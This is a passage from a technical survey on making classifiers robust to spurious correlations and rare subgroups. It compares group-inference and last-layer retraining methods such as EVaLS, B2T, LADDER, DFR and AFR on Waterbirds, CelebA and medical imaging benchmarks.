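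Group labels on the validation set cannot help with a group that is missing from it. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a task with missing groups from photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The task was to predict an object's shape, but each shape appeared in only some of the colours in the training and validation sets. When half of the combinations were missing, ERM reached a group-balanced accuracy of 47.7% and Just Train Twice 48.9%, roughly the share of combinations present in the training data. The uLA method reached 80.5%. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute this gain to the pretraining, since the linear classifier did not recover the colour well on this task.

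### EVaLS: choosing a new last layer by its worst environment

XRM and uLA both train additional networks to find the groups. Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS), introduced by Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, starts from a finished ERM classifier and changes only its last layer. It doesn't need the original training data, but it does need held-out examples with class labels, which it splits at random into two parts.

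EVaLS refits the last layer on examples selected from the first part. Within each class, it sorts the examples by the original classifier's loss and keeps the *k* with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest. Rare groups are overrepresented among the high-loss examples and common groups among the low-loss ones, so combining the two should give a more balanced set.

The second part of EVaLS replaces the validation set's group labels with inferred environments. It splits the validation set into two environments using EIIL, a method from Creager and colleagues that looks for the split on which a model most violates invariance, and then divides each environment by class. EVaLS tries several values of *k* and other settings, and keeps the last layer with the highest accuracy on the worst of these subsets.

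#### When the two ends can balance the groups

Ghaznavi and colleagues analyse the sampling step for a class with one common and one rare group. They assume the classifier's scores within each group are Gaussian. If the rare group's scores are more spread out than the common group's, there are always two cut-off points beyond which the examples contain equal shares of both groups. If the rare group's scores are less spread out, balance is possible only under further conditions, for example that the rare group is not too small given the distance between the two groups' average scores.

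The measured scores met the simpler condition. In the blond class of CelebA, their standard deviation was 7.64 for the rare group and 6.48 for the common one. In Waterbirds, the corresponding values were 6.97 and 4.75 for one class, but nearly equal for the other, at 6.31 and 6.23.

The theorem guarantees that suitable cut-off points exist but doesn't give their locations. These cut-offs may also leave different numbers of examples at the two ends, while EVaLS always takes *k* from each. *k* therefore has to be chosen in the validation step. Waterbirds is not a demanding test of the sampling, because the backgrounds in its validation set are already balanced. CelebA is a better test if blond men are as rare in its validation set as in its training set.

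#### How well inferred environments replace true groups for tuning

Ghaznavi and colleagues also ran the same method using true group labels to choose the settings, which shows how much worst-group accuracy the method loses when it uses inferred environments instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over three runs. UrbanCars is a dataset of car pictures with more than one shortcut.

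| Dataset | Settings chosen by inferred environments | Settings chosen by true groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% ± 3.1 | 89.4% ± 0.3 |
| CelebA | 85.3% ± 0.4 | 84.6% ± 1.6 |
| UrbanCars | 82.1% ± 0.9 | 83.5% ± 1.7 |

The differences are small, although the Waterbirds results varied much more without group labels. This comparison is cleaner than one between different methods because it uses the same last-layer method and held-out data throughout.

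The environments are useful only if the rare group is more common in one than in the other. For each class, Ghaznavi and colleagues measured the difference between the rare group's shares of the two environments. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on the datasets with shortcuts, but it was only 0.8 for the rarer class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 for two of the three MultiNLI classes. In these classes, the worst environment has almost the same mix of groups as the whole class, so its accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the rare group. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore do not apply the fully label-free version to CivilComments or MultiNLI.

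True labels can also be a poor guide if they describe only one of several shortcuts. To test this, Ghaznavi and colleagues built pictures with a vehicle or an animal in the top half and a digit or an item of clothing in the bottom half. The task was to tell vehicles from animals. The bottom object's type and colour both correlated with the class, but the group labels covered only the type. The table gives worst-group accuracy over all combinations of class, type and colour, for two strengths of the colour shortcut.

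| Method | Labels for object type used for | Colour matches the class in 90% | Colour matches the class in 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 50.6% | 36.8% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced groups | Refitting and tuning | 60.2% | 42.7% |
| EVaLS with labelled validation groups | Tuning | 63.6% | 48.5% |
| EVaLS | Nothing | 67.1% | 51.2% |

Apart from ERM, methods did better the less they used the incomplete labels. The difference between the two versions of EVaLS is modest compared with the variation between runs, especially at 90%, where the label-free version had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The improvement over ERM came with a large drop in average accuracy, from 95.4% for ERM to 77.5% for EVaLS with the stronger colour shortcut.

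## Turning a described failure category into a training group

XRM, EVaLS and similar methods infer groups as lists of examples, so a developer has to look through the pictures to find out what the examples in a group have in common. A category described in words, such as "waterbirds in a forest", is easier to work with because a person can check whether the classifier fails on it and use the description to sort training examples or collect new ones.

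Getting from such a category to a better classifier takes five steps:

1. Find a slice of held-out data on which the classifier does badly.
2. Describe in words what its examples have in common.
3. Check that the classifier also fails on other examples that fit the description.
4. Decide for every training example whether it fits.
5. Retrain with the resulting groups, or add data of the described kind.

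### Finding a slice and naming it

Domino, the slice discovery method, covers the first two steps. It represents each image by its CLIP embedding. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, whose outputs lie in the same space, so a picture lands close to a sentence that describes it. Domino looks for slices whose members lie close together in this space and also share the same kind of error. It fits a mixture of *k* slices to the held-out examples by maximizing

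$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here *z_i* is an example's embedding, *y_i* its true class and ŷ_i the classifier's prediction. *P*(*S_j*) is the share of the data in slice *j*, and the embeddings within a slice follow a Gaussian distribution. The exponent γ sets how much the class and the prediction affect the clustering. Domino would group examples by appearance alone if γ were zero, and only by true and predicted class if γ were very large.

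To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For a slice of waterbirds in forests, this removes most of what all waterbirds share and should leave something close to "forest". Domino then picks the phrase that best matches the result from a list of thousands.

*Domino* reports results for 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a classifier and a slice known in advance. Some slices are rare subclasses, some contradict a correlation in the training data, and some have many wrong labels. The main measure is precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images that belong to the true slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the top-ranked name was the slice's correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of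 slice.

Domino's advantage was largest for rare and mislabelled slices. On photographs in these slices, its average precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE's clustering on the same embeddings. But for slices that contradict a correlation, a baseline that only sorts images by true and predicted class did better than Domino. This is plausible because the mistakes of a classifier that relies on a shortcut already contain much of the information that the clustering is supposed to add.

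Precision also depended on the choice of embedding. For classifiers trained on real photographs, CLIP and BiT embeddings worked equally well, and both gave precision almost 15 points higher than the classifier's own features did. GEORGE, in contrast, had mostly done better with its own network's features. The two results conflict less for shortcuts, because the classifier's features came much closer to CLIP's precision on correlation slices.

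### Several slices in one class

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues use a simpler search. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict from an image's CLIP embedding whether the original network will classify the image correctly. The SVM separates the two sets of embeddings with a flat boundary, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary runs from easy images to hard ones. A caption whose embedding points in the same direction describes the failure.

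One test of this method used celebrity faces, where the task was to tell old people from young ones and most of the old people in the training data were men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the SVM flagged. The SVM's accuracy at predicting the network's mistakes on held-out images also gives a rough measure of how consistent a failure is. If that accuracy is low, there may be no simple pattern to describe. In tests with planted correlations, it rose with the strength of the correlation.

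One direction per class can represent only one failure. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) looks for several. It first trains a copy of the network with a strong ℓ2 penalty, which pushes the network towards the shortcut and makes the failures more pronounced. It tries several penalty strengths and keeps the one for which the probability of the correct class varies most within each class, because wide variation suggests a clear division between images that fit the shortcut and images that contradict it. It then fits a separate mixture model to each class, using the biased network's outputs and CLIP embeddings.

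The table gives precision-at-10 for all three methods. NICO++ is a photo collection that Yenamandra and colleagues arranged into six classes and six settings. Each class appears mostly in one setting, such as birds on grass, so the other five settings form slices that don't fit the correlation. The percentages give the strength of that correlation.

| Dataset | Failure directions | Domino | FACTS |
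|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The methods perform similarly on the two standard benchmarks but differ clearly on NICO++. Much of FACTS's lead comes from its biased network. Precision at the strongest correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.36 when an ordinary network's outputs replaced those of the biased network.

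Ten images may be enough to show a person what a slice contains, but a training group needs all of its members. Yenamandra and colleagues therefore also took as many top-ranked images as the true slice contains. At the strongest correlation, only 34% of these were correct for FACTS and 15% for Domino. A training group made directly from such a slice would consist mostly of the wrong images, which is a good reason to assign examples by the description instead. FACTS discovers slices but does no retraining.

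### What a description leaves out

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested discovery methods on synthetic images, which let them train networks with known blind spots. How well the methods worked depended partly on how many blind spots a network had and which features defined them. They also checked their findings on real photographs. Success on Waterbirds, which has one shortcut and one rare group per class, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a network that fails in several ways.

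The description of a slice can be wrong even when the model does underperform on that slice. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, people looked at slices and formed hypotheses about where the model fails. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. For example, if the slice shows birds in forests, the real problem might be dim light. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same slice, so two developers could build different training groups from it.

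A developer therefore has to test the description on new images. Examining more images from the slice is not enough, since the search selected them partly because the classifier got them wrong.

### A worked check

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, provide a useful set of candidates to check. Their method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), runs a captioning program on the misclassified images of each class and extracts up to 20 common keywords. It then scores each keyword by how much closer it is, on average, to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones:

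$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here sim is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword *a* and a set of images. These are some of the candidates for the waterbird class, on which the classifier had an overall accuracy of 75.6%.

| Keyword | Score | Accuracy on its images |
|---|---|---|
| forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| tree | 1.45 | 41.7% |
| branch | 1.20 | 35.7% |
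| area | −0.09 | 0.0% |
| eagle | −0.69 | 95.5% |
| great bird | −0.80 | 0.0% |

The low accuracies for "area" and "great bird" are probably due to chance, though they would make these words the worst failures in the dataset if accuracy were the only criterion. The percentages are consistent with very small counts (41.7% could be 5 of 12, and 35.7% could be 5 of 14). B2T also takes its keywords only from captions of misclassified images, so a word that occurs in a single caption would always have 0% accuracy. The similarity score removes both words, since B2T only forms groups from keywords that score above 1.0. But the score doesn't measure the error rate, so the developer needs a labelled sample to estimate it.

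Suppose the developer wants to check "waterbirds in a forest". They gather images that fit the description from data that played no part in the search, draw 50 at random and look at each one to confirm the bird and the background. The classifier gets 20 of the 50 wrong, an error rate of 40%, compared with 24.4% for waterbirds overall. A standard confidence interval for an error rate *p* measured on *n* images, the Wilson interval, is

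$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval (*z* = 1.96) runs from 27.6% to 53.8%. It lies entirely above 24.4%, so the failure looks real if this was the only slice checked.

If the developer checked all 40 keywords for the two classes, the evidence is weaker, because about one of the 40 categories would pass this test by chance even if none were harder than its class. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of slices checked, which raises *z* to 3.23.

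| Slices checked | Images labelled | Errors | Interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 27.6% to 53.8% |
| 40 | 50 | 20 | 21.3% to 62.1% |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 25.9% to 56.0% |
| 40 | 200 | 80 | 29.6% to 51.4% |

After the correction, 50 images are no longer enough to rule out an ordinary error rate, and 100 are barely enough. This calculation treats the class error rate of 24.4% as exact, although it is an estimate. On fresh images, the correction only has to cover the slices the developer checks, however many the search considered, so picking two or three promising slices first takes fewer images. No simple correction works on the images used for the search, because the search already favoured mistakes.

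Labelling the sample by hand can also reveal that the classifier was right and the original label was wrong. Kim and colleagues found "bee" as a keyword for ImageNet pictures that were labelled as flies and counted as misclassified, and some of those pictures showed bees. The developer should correct such labels before retraining.

### Assigning groups by keyword

B2T uses CLIP again to group the training images by the surviving keywords. It puts each keyword into a sentence, such as "a photo of a bird in the forest", and assigns each image to the group whose sentences are closest to it. For Waterbirds, keywords such as "forest" indicate a land background and keywords such as "ocean" indicate water. For CelebA, B2T compares each image with "man" or "male" and with an empty description. It then combines these assignments with the class labels to form the groups for group DRO.

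Kim and colleagues compared the result with group DRO trained on the true groups. Besides the two standard benchmarks, they used MetaShift, in which cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The percentages show how much weight the rare combinations have in training. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | ERM | B2T groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
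| CelebA | 47.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| MetaShift, 2 classes, 12% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| MetaShift, 2 classes, 6% | 47.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| MetaShift, 2 classes, 1% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| MetaShift, 10 classes, 12% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| MetaShift, 10 classes, 6% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| MetaShift, 10 classes, 1% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 66.3% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the inferred groups worked as well as the true ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in the human labels may explain why the inferred groups scored slightly higher, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On MetaShift, the true groups did better in five of the six settings, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. With two classes, B2T still recovered 88% to 97% of the gain from true groups.

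These results depend on favourable conditions. CLIP recognises gender and outdoor scenery well, and a person chose sentence templates to suit each dataset. Kim and colleagues also tuned the training settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but did not state whether they used the true groups or the inferred ones. If they used the true groups, the method needed a group-labelled validation set.

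They argue that a meaningless keyword does no harm because it only produces a random subset. In their test, adding the keyword "face" to "man" lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 90.4% to 90.0%. But the test kept the correct keyword, "man", so it does not show what happens when the search misses the real failure.

B2T also needs captions that mention the relevant attribute. On chest X-rays, the captioning program produced nonsense such as "broken nose", and on satellite pictures its descriptions were too general to be useful. B2T therefore cannot address the hidden chest-drain problem unless someone trains a specialised captioning model.

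### Categories proposed by a language model

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use existing medical reports for X-rays and ask a language model to interpret them. Their method has six steps:

1. Learn a linear mapping from the classifier's features to the image embeddings of a model like CLIP.
2. For each class, subtract the average mapped features of the misclassified images from those of the correctly classified ones.
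3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports.
4. Have a language model propose attributes that the classifier may depend on, with five test sentences for each.
5. Score every held-out image by its similarity to the test sentences, and use the score to decide whether the image has the attribute.
6. For each attribute, refit the classifier's last layer on held-out images balanced by that attribute.

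For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mention chest tubes, so the language model can propose that the classifier depends on the tubes. Unlike B2T, which is used to find features present in the failing images, this approach gives a description of what those images lack.

The assignment rule in step 5 converts the similarity to a probability and counts the attribute as present if the probability is above 0.5. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a similarity of zero, so the rule works only if images without the attribute have similarities below zero. For a new image, LADDER uses the last layer belonging to the attribute with the highest similarity.

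The table compares worst-group accuracy with two methods that use true group labels: group DRO, and last-layer retraining on held-out data balanced by the true groups. For the X-rays, the worst group is patients with a collapsed lung but no drain. For the two mammogram collections, it is patients with cancer or another abnormality but no calcifications.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last layer, true groups | LADDER |
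|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 60.3% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RSNA mammograms | 69.8% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| VinDr mammograms | 45.6% | 67.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

LADDER has the highest score on every dataset, but this does not show that its inferred labels are better than the true ones, because the methods also differ in how they train. Group DRO learns from the training set, while LADDER refits its last layer on held-out data, which on Waterbirds has evenly balanced backgrounds. Last-layer retraining with true groups is a closer comparison, but it produces a single last layer, while LADDER trains one for each attribute. A fairer test of the labels would run LADDER's procedure with the true labels.

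The medical results need some caution. Ghosh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0 over three runs for all of them, so the table doesn't show how much they vary. ERM's accuracy on patients without a drain is 60.3% in this comparison but about 31% in the paper's slice analysis, and they don't explain the difference. For the slice analysis, they inferred which images show a drain, so the two figures may cover different patients.

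Ghosh and colleagues also ran their retraining procedure on slices from Domino and FACTS. Worst-group accuracy was lower than with LADDER's own slices in all their experiments, which suggests that the quality of the categories does affect the final classifier. Better captions helped as well. When GPT-4o wrote the captions, LADDER's worst-group accuracy rose to 93.1% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA. (The paper's text gives 94.5% and 91.9%, which does not match its table.)

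Sometimes the description refers to an attribute already in the data. Given patient records instead of captions, the language model proposed that a cancer classifier depended on age, and accuracy was 19.5 points higher for patients aged 70 or over than for the rest. The records include each patient's age, so nobody has to infer group membership from the image.

*CASPER* (2026), which uses slices to choose tests for systems built on language models, describes a second version of LADDER that reweights examples instead of balancing them. The balanced version performed better.

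### Adding data instead of changing weights

A developer can also use the description to find new examples that match it. Because extra data often helps anyway, the appropriate baseline is a model trained on the same amount of new data chosen without regard to the failure.

Jain and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided into 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. In every broad class, they removed most of the training images of one subclass, such as beavers in the aquatic mammals class. The caption that best matched the SVM's failure direction named the depleted subclass in 80% of the broad classes. They then used the SVM to choose the hardest-looking images from a separate pool and added the same number to every broad class.

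Accuracy on the depleted subclasses rose more than with random images or images on which the original network had low confidence. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. This is direct evidence that targeted data can help a weak category more than untargeted data. However, in this experiment the missing images were known to be the cause, and the pool contained more images of that kind. When no such pool exists, a developer can give the caption to an image generator. Jain and colleagues report that fine-tuning on generated images also made the classifier more reliable on the difficult categories.

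A developer can also act on a slice without training. *Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022), which finds slices in text data, illustrates its last step by reversing the classifier's predictions on examples likely to be wrong. With two classes, this helps only if more than half of the predictions in the slice are wrong. The forest slice from the worked check has an error rate of 40%, so reversing the predictions there would lower accuracy from 60% to 40%.

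For language models, *EvalTree* (2025) sorts a benchmark's questions into described categories. A language model writes down which capability each question tests. The method converts these descriptions to embeddings and clusters them repeatedly to build a tree, with broad capabilities near the top and individual questions at the bottom. A language model then summarises each branch, and the tested model's accuracy on each branch's questions shows where it is weak. A developer could use a weak branch's description to request or generate training questions of that kind.

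Checking every branch of a tree like this can turn up weaknesses that aren't real. Suppose a model answers 60% of all questions correctly, with no real weak spots, and the tree has 50 branches of 20 questions each. About three of those branches will show an accuracy of 40% or less by chance. On new questions, their accuracy will return to about 60% with or without training, so any training done in between will seem to have worked. To find out whether the targeting helped, the developer would have to train a second model on the same amount of untargeted data and test both models on new questions from the weak branches.

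## Retraining on imperfect groups, and where a few labels help most

Clustering, error sets and keywords all assign a group to each training example. A developer then has to choose how to train on those groups and whether to retrain all or part of the network. If a few true group labels are available, the developer also has to decide how to use them.

### Ways to use the same groups

The main options for retraining are group DRO, reweighting (giving examples from smaller groups larger fixed weights) and subsampling (discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest). Each can be used to train the whole network or only its last layer.

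In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) compared these options using true group labels, so errors in the groups did not affect the results. They trained a network with ERM on 70% of the training data, then used the other 30%, with its group labels, for a second round of training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Second round of training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
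|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, reweighting | 87.1% | 85.0% | 67.0% | 56.4% |
| Last layer, subsampling | 81.1% | 86.1% | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Last layer, group DRO | 90.2% | 90.4% | 78.0% | 69.1% |
| Whole network, group DRO | 79.8% | 78.3% | 75.1% | 69.1% |

With group DRO, retraining the whole network did worse than retraining the last layer on three of the four datasets, even though Nguyen and colleagues tuned the regularization strength for whole-network retraining. The labelled 30% of Waterbirds contains only about 17 waterbirds on land, which a full network can easily memorise.

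The table is less reliable for ranking group DRO, reweighting and subsampling. With 17 images per group, subsampling leaves only 68 Waterbirds images, so the result depends heavily on which ones remain. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, found that subsampling and reweighting the last layer's training data worked equally well on CelebA, at about 86%, and proved that the two have the same solution with unlimited data. In a separate test on CelebA, averaging ten subsampled classifiers raised worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3% and cut its standard deviation from 3.3 points to 0.5.

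### What ordinary training has already learned

Retraining just the last layer can work only if the fixed features already contain the information the classifier needs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a test of this in which the backgrounds were removed from the Waterbirds test pictures. An ERM network trained on the standard data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal pictures but 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background scored 94.0% on the grey pictures, although its worst-group accuracy on the normal ones was 38.4%. The two networks trained with backgrounds had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

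Kirichenko and colleagues therefore proposed deep feature reweighting, or DFR:

1. Train a network on the training data with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. From a held-out set with group labels, take every example of the smallest group and equally many random examples of each other group.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the features of these examples, with an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many of its weights to exactly zero.
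5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the resulting classifiers.

Using the standard validation sets as held-out data, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. The penalty is important because the Waterbirds classifier learns weights for 2,048 features from about 500 images. Without the penalty, its worst-group accuracy was 87.7%.

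DFR also works when the first network appears to have learned only the shortcut. On the five-class coloured digits that Zhang and colleagues used, ERM's worst-group accuracy was zero when 99.5% of each class shared one colour, and DFR raised it to 80.4%.

But DFR can't recover information that the features lack. The standard Waterbirds results use a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Without pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9%, because 4,795 pictures are too few to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training pictures, it reached 85.0% without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, they could not accurately recover the vehicle type from the features.

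### Refitting without group labels

DFR needs group labels in step 3. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace them with weights based on how badly the first network does on each example. Their method, AFR, trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and refits its last layer on the other 20%. Each example in the second part has the weight

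$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, \exp(-\gamma\, \hat p_i)$$

Here *p̂_i* is the probability the first network gives the correct class, β is one divided by the number of examples in that class, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. With γ at 4.4, an example with a *p̂* of 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as one in the same class with a *p̂* of 0.95. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one so that accuracy on the common groups doesn't fall too far.

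Unlike Just Train Twice, AFR can train its first network to convergence, because it measures *p̂* on examples held out from that network's training. AFR adds about 6% to the training time of ERM, compared with 205% for Just Train Twice.

On Waterbirds, a γ of 4.4 split the total weight fairly evenly among the four groups (23%, 15%, 31% and 31%), and worst-group accuracy was 90.4%. On CelebA, no value of γ came close to balancing the groups, and worst-group accuracy was only 82.0%. Blond men have the lowest accuracy, but the next-worst group, presumably blond women, is 14 times as large, so a higher γ gives most of the extra weight to the larger group. When Qiu and colleagues used true group labels to balance the weights, the same refit reached 86%.

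A better formula would not have solved this problem. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the weights that best balance the groups, using only the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups in CelebA either. This suggests that the predictions do not contain enough information to tell blond men from the other poorly classified faces, which would also limit Just Train Twice.

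#### Errors and disagreement

SELF (LaBonte et al., 2023) selects examples instead of weighting all of them. One version selects the held-out examples that the first network misclassifies. Others select examples on which the network's predictions differ from those of a more regularized version, such as a copy saved earlier in training or one with some units switched off at random. SELF then balances the selected examples by class and fine-tunes the last layer on them.

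Stromberg and colleagues quote figures of 92.6% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA for the version based on mistakes, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points on CelebA. On a four-group version of CivilComments, SELF reached 62.7%, while balancing the classes alone gave about 81.5%. Stromberg and colleagues suspect that balancing the selected comments by class leaves very few to train on, since toxic comments are rare.

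#### Limiting how the last layer can change

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use the same exponential weights as AFR, without the class factor, but allow a much smaller change to the classifier. Their method, MARLA, is meant for cases where some or all of the relevant groups are unknown. (The first version of the paper had a different title and a different name for the method.)

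MARLA first computes a weighted covariance matrix of the held-out examples' features, which describes how the features vary when poorly predicted examples count most. It keeps the *k* directions with the most variation and learns a correction that can use only those:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^{\top} V_k^{\top} z(x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the original network's class scores, *z*(*x*) is its features, and *V_k* holds the *k* directions. Training changes only *A*, which starts at zero, so the new classifier initially gives the same scores as the old one. With two classes, 2,048 features and *k* = 10, training adjusts 20 numbers, while refitting the whole last layer would adjust about 4,100.

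Using so few parameters reduces the risk of overfitting, but the correction can only use information that lies in the chosen directions. The leading directions of the covariance are those in which the poorly predicted examples vary most, and they may not include the feature that would correct the errors. Gourabathina and colleagues use validation data to choose *k* from values that cover between 50% and 90% of the weighted variation.

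### How accurate the groups have to be

Small errors in the common groups can badly contaminate a rare one. Stromberg and colleagues analyse this for two equally common classes and a two-valued attribute. Each of the two rare groups makes up a share π of the data, and a share *p* of the attribute labels are wrong at random. According to the noisy labels, the share of each rare group is

$$\pi_p = (1-p)\,\pi + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)$$

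If a developer subsamples until the four labelled groups have equal sizes, the true share of each rare group is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{4\,\pi_p} + \frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\pi_p\right)}$$

The next table applies the formulas to a π of 2.5%, which means that 5% of the data contradict the shortcut, as in Waterbirds.

| Wrong attribute labels | Precision of a labelled rare group | True share of both rare groups after balancing |
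|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 16% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |

Common examples outnumber rare ones by 19 to 1, so at an error rate *p* of 5%, half the examples labelled as rare are actually common. Under further assumptions about the features, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as *p* rises and reaches ERM's level at 50%. Their proof covers linear classifiers trained with a squared loss on unlimited data, and the result is the same for subsampling and reweighting.

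They also added random errors to the attribute labels of real datasets and refitted the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Wrong attribute labels | CelebA, subsampling | CelebA, reweighting | MultiNLI, subsampling | MultiNLI, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| 5% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 65.3% | 65.9% |

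On MultiNLI, a refit without balancing scored 65.4%, so a 5% label error rate removed more than half of the benefit of balancing and a 10% rate removed nearly all of it. On CelebA, balancing by class alone, which needs no gender labels, scored about 74%, compared with 44.3% for the unbalanced refit. The gender labels added only about 12 points, and a 20% error rate removed more than half of that, so comparing against the unbalanced refit makes CelebA seem less sensitive to label errors than it is. On Waterbirds, the errors had almost no effect because the held-out set already has equal numbers of each bird on land and water.

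Stromberg and colleagues use these results to argue for Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), a method that ignores attribute labels. RAD first fits a linear classifier to the network's features with a very strong ℓ1 penalty, so that it relies on the shortcut. It treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as the rare group, then refits the last layer with extra weight on them. RAD scored 83.5% on CelebA and 68.5% on MultiNLI. When 10% of the group labels were wrong, it beat both reweighting and subsampling, which use those labels, on both datasets. At 5%, it beat only reweighting on CelebA and only subsampling on MultiNLI, although the abstract describes RAD as better than methods that use group labels even at that error rate. RAD still needs some correct labels, because Stromberg and colleagues chose its settings on a clean group-labelled set.

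Random noise is only a rough model of the errors that group inference makes. For example, many of the extra images in Just Train Twice's error set for Waterbirds helped correct the class imbalance, a benefit that uniformly random errors don't provide.

GIC (Group Inference via data Comparison) trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute, aiming to find the groups more precisely. The noise formula supports this aim when the rare groups are very small. In the example above, reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% raises the precision of the inferred rare groups from 32% to 50%. But if balancing the classes already achieves most of the gain, as on CivilComments, more precise groups can add little.

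#### Partial membership

Some examples don't clearly belong to one group, such as a bird on a beach with both sand and sea in view. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let such an example count partly towards several groups. Their method, PG-DRO, trains a classifier on a small labelled set to predict the spurious attribute, and uses its probabilities as group memberships. It then minimizes the largest of the group losses

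$$L_g = \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell_i + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i q_{ig}$$

where *q_ig* is the probability that example *i* belongs to group *g* and ℓ_*i* is its loss. The last term is the correction for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues added to group DRO. If a waterbird picture has a 60% chance of showing land, 0.6 of it counts towards the land group and 0.4 towards the water group.

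With group labels for the validation set only, PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. In the same study, group DRO, which also used true group labels for the training data, reached 90.7% and 88.7%. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so predicted groups can work as well as true ones. Ghosal and Li also report that group probabilities worked better than hard assignments with every inference method they tried.

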